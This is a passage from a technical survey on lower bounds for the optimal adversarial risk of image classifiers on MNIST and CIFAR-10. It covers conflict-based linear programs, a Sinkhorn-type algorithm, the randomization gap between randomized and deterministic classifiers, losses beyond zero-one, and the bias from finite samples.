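Trained networks do far worse than the optimum. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training, on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, and attacked the networks on the same images. The error rate under attack stayed near 0.6 at a radius where the optimum is close to 0, while random guessing among the three classes gives 0.67. Larger networks helped only at ε = 1, the smallest radius in that comparison. Leaving out the training images that even the optimal classifier cannot fully protect raised the error rate on all the images from 0.57 to 0.64 at ε = 3. The attack may have missed some errors, in which case the networks are even further from the optimum.

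Networks with certified robustness are also far from the optimal risk. The best ones that Dai and colleagues found had a certified error of 0.44 on MNIST at ε = 2, 0.6 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, and 0.8 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. Dai and colleagues give the optimum as 0 in each case. The MNIST figure must be rounded. The digits 1, 4 and 7 make up nearly a third of the data and have an optimum of 0.0045 by themselves, so the ten-class optimum is at least 0.001.

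### A faster algorithm and the error from leaving out conflicts

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, solve the attacker's half of the problem for 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, under both the Euclidean and the ℓ∞ norm. To find conflicts of k images, their program merges two conflicts of k − 1 images that share k − 2 of them, then checks whether the result is also a conflict. This check is easy under the ℓ∞ norm because it only tests whether some boxes overlap.

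The experiments compare linear programming with a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm that adds a reward, weighted by η, for attacks that spread mass over many conflicts. The best attack then has a simple exponential formula with one adjustable number per image. The algorithm repeatedly picks the class whose mass is furthest from its required values and rescales it. The number of steps needed to come within δ of the optimum is proportional to the number of conflicts, apart from factors for the number of classes, the largest conflict size, 1/δ² and the logarithm of the sample size. The algorithm was much faster than linear programming at large radii, but the risks it computed were somewhat too low because η was not zero.

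With 100 images in each of ten classes, there are 10²⁰ ways to choose one image per class, but only 120 million ways to choose three images of different classes. García Trillos and colleagues prove a limit on the error from ignoring larger conflicts. If the optimal attack places a mass z_k on conflicts of k images, then keeping only conflicts of up to L images lowers the computed risk by at most

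Σ (k/L − 1) z_k, with the sum over all k above L.

The proof divides the mass of each large conflict equally among its subsets of L images. For instance, a triple with mass z becomes three pairs with mass z/2 each. The total mass rises from z to 3z/2, so the error is at most z/2.

In practice the error was small. The curves for pairs and triples were nearly identical for risks below 0.3. In a smaller test, with four classes of 50 images, García Trillos and colleagues could include every conflict, and in almost all cases the pairs alone gave the exact optimum up to a risk of about 0.3. Above that, the results differed more, especially under the ℓ∞ norm. This is plausible because under that norm any three images that conflict in pairs also conflict as a triple, so a program limited to pairs omits more real constraints. García Trillos and colleagues consider such high risks irrelevant in practice,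 since a risk of 0.2 is already a reason to train with a smaller radius.

### How large the randomization gap could be

All these optima are for randomized classifiers, so they are lower bounds on the risk of deterministic classifiers, but they do not show that any deterministic classifier reaches them. Computing the deterministic optimum requires solving the integer program, which is NP-hard. Dai and colleagues only bound this optimum, and García Trillos and colleagues do not consider it. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that powerful solvers for integer programs exist, but they apply the theory to small constructed examples. None of these papers computes the deterministic optimum for images, so none gives the randomization gap on real data.

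However, the published figures do limit the gap. The rule described earlier, with a random threshold and a random default label, turns any randomized classifier into deterministic ones. With K classes, their average risk exceeds the randomized classifier's risk by at most (1 − 2/K) times the latter. The gap is therefore at most a third of the randomized optimum for three classes, which gives the last column of the table, and at most 0.8 times the optimum for ten.

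This also bears on the randomized ensembles tested on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount moves an image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Dai and colleagues report an optimal risk of 0 on the training set even at a distance of 2, so the randomization gap on those images at 8/255 is zero, at least to the precision of their figure. The ensembles were tested on other images, but the zero gap is consistent with the earlier explanation that the ensembles' advantage over a single network comes from limits on network size.

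Dai and colleagues have another upper bound on the deterministic optimum, which generalizes a theorem by Caro and Wei about graphs. Give each image v a weight w_v, and draw images at random in proportion to their weights, over and over. Protect an image if it comes up before every image that conflicts with it. No two protected images conflict, and the chance that v is protected is

w_v / (w_v + total weight of the images in conflict with v).

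Some deterministic classifier does at least as well as this procedure does on average. Dai and colleagues use the success probabilities from the program with pairs as the weights. In the triangle, every weight is 1/2 and every image is protected with probability 1/3, which gives the correct deterministic risk of 2/3.

The randomization gap is at most the difference between this upper bound and the lower bounds for randomized classifiers. On the full ten-class training sets, the bounds are nearly equal at small radii, and Dai and colleagues expect deterministic and randomized classifiers to differ little there. The upper bound rises sharply from about ε = 3 on MNIST and ε = 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Beyond those radii, the difference between the bounds could reflect a real randomization gap or just a loose bound.

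The program with pairs always has an optimal solution in which every success probability is 0, 1/2 or 1, which also helps explain why larger conflicts matter so little. If no probability is 1/2, this solution gives a deterministic classifier, and larger conflicts change nothing. If images with the value 1/2 make up a share s of the data, the rounding method described earlier limits the gap to s(1/2 − 1/K). Dai and colleagues find that many images have values near 1/2 at large radii. A gap can exist even when the programs with pairs and triples give the same result. In the triangle with ε below 0.577, both give 1/2, but the gap can be 1/6.

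Judging by which classes conflict most, a gap seems more likely on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On MNIST at ε = 3, the digit pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have by far the highest two-class risks. If these were the only conflicts, the conflict graph would be bipartite, since every conflict would involve a 9, and there would be no gap. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the highest risks are for birds and deer, birds and frogs, and frogs and deer. Conflicts among three classes can form the triangles and odd holes that a gap requires.

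An exact computation may be feasible even though the problem is NP-hard. A 1975 theorem of Nemhauser and Trotter implies that some optimal deterministic solution matches the solution of the program for pairs wherever the latter is 0 or 1. The integer program then only has to be solved for the variables with value 1/2, which are rare at small radii.

### Lower bounds for other losses

In 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos extended the lower bounds to a family of losses that includes both the zero-one loss and cross-entropy. If q is the probability of the correct label, the loss is

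(1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

This loss equals the zero-one loss 1 − q when α = 0 and approaches the cross-entropy −log q as α approaches 1. The objective changes but the conflict constraints do not, so the problem is still convex. The loss increases with α, so the zero-one optimum is also a lower bound for cross-entropy, but often a loose one. For example, when three equally common classes are completely confused, the optimal zero-one loss is 0.67 and the optimal cross-entropy is log 3, or about 1.10.

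They computed the bounds for 50 images each of the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with α equal to 0, 0.75 and 1. The bounds rose with α and with the radius, and limiting conflicts to pairs made little difference at small radii. For cross-entropy under the ℓ∞ norm, their solver failed to converge at large radii, where the bound for α = 0.75 is a useful substitute. They also cite Penka's 2025 genetic column generation method for computing the zero-one bounds.

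These results cannot show whether deterministic classifiers can attain the optimal adversarial risk under the zero-one loss. Cross-entropy is infinite for a wrong answer given with certainty, so a deterministic classifier has infinite loss whenever its adversarial risk is positive. Even in the two-point example with masses 0.6 and 0.4, minimizing cross-entropy means giving the labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on the overlap. Drawing labels with those probabilities gives an adversarial risk of 0.48, compared with 0.4 for the best deterministic classifier.

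### What a finite sample can reveal

The optimal risk for a sample tends to be lower than the optimal risk for the distribution it came from. A fixed classifier's risk, averaged over samples, equals its risk on the distribution, but the linear program fits the classifier to the sample. In an extreme case, the labels are coin flips unrelated to the images, so every classifier is wrong half the time on the distribution, even without an attacker. But if all the sampled images are more than 2ε apart, a classifier can give each image's label to every point within ε of it, so the optimal risk for the sample is 0.

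On MNIST, going from 1,000 images per class to the full training set, with about 6,000 per class, raises the optimal risk from 0.088 to 0.110 at ε = 3 and more than doubles it at ε = 2. The table doesn't show where the increase would stop. Dai and colleagues note that the test images give similar results to an equally large sample of training images. We would expect this even if both results were far too low, because two samples of the same size have the same bias.

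The randomization gap of a sample can be larger or smaller than the true gap, because it is the difference between two optimal risks that are both too low. For the triangle with masses of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the true gap is zero, but a sample with one point from each corner has equal masses and a gap of 1/6. If the true masses are equal, the true gap is 1/6, but a sample that misses one corner has only two classes and no gap.

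At small radii, few images conflict. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. An image at such a distance has no conflicts until ε exceeds 4, more than twice the 1.74 that corresponds to 8/255. On MNIST, the averages range from 4.3 for the digit 1 to 7.1 for the digit 0. Some pairs are much closer than average, but at the radii common in tests of CIFAR-10 networks, the optimal risk on the sample is close to zero for both deterministic and randomized classifiers. A gap between their optimal risks on the underlying distribution could go unnoticed because the sampled images are too far apart.
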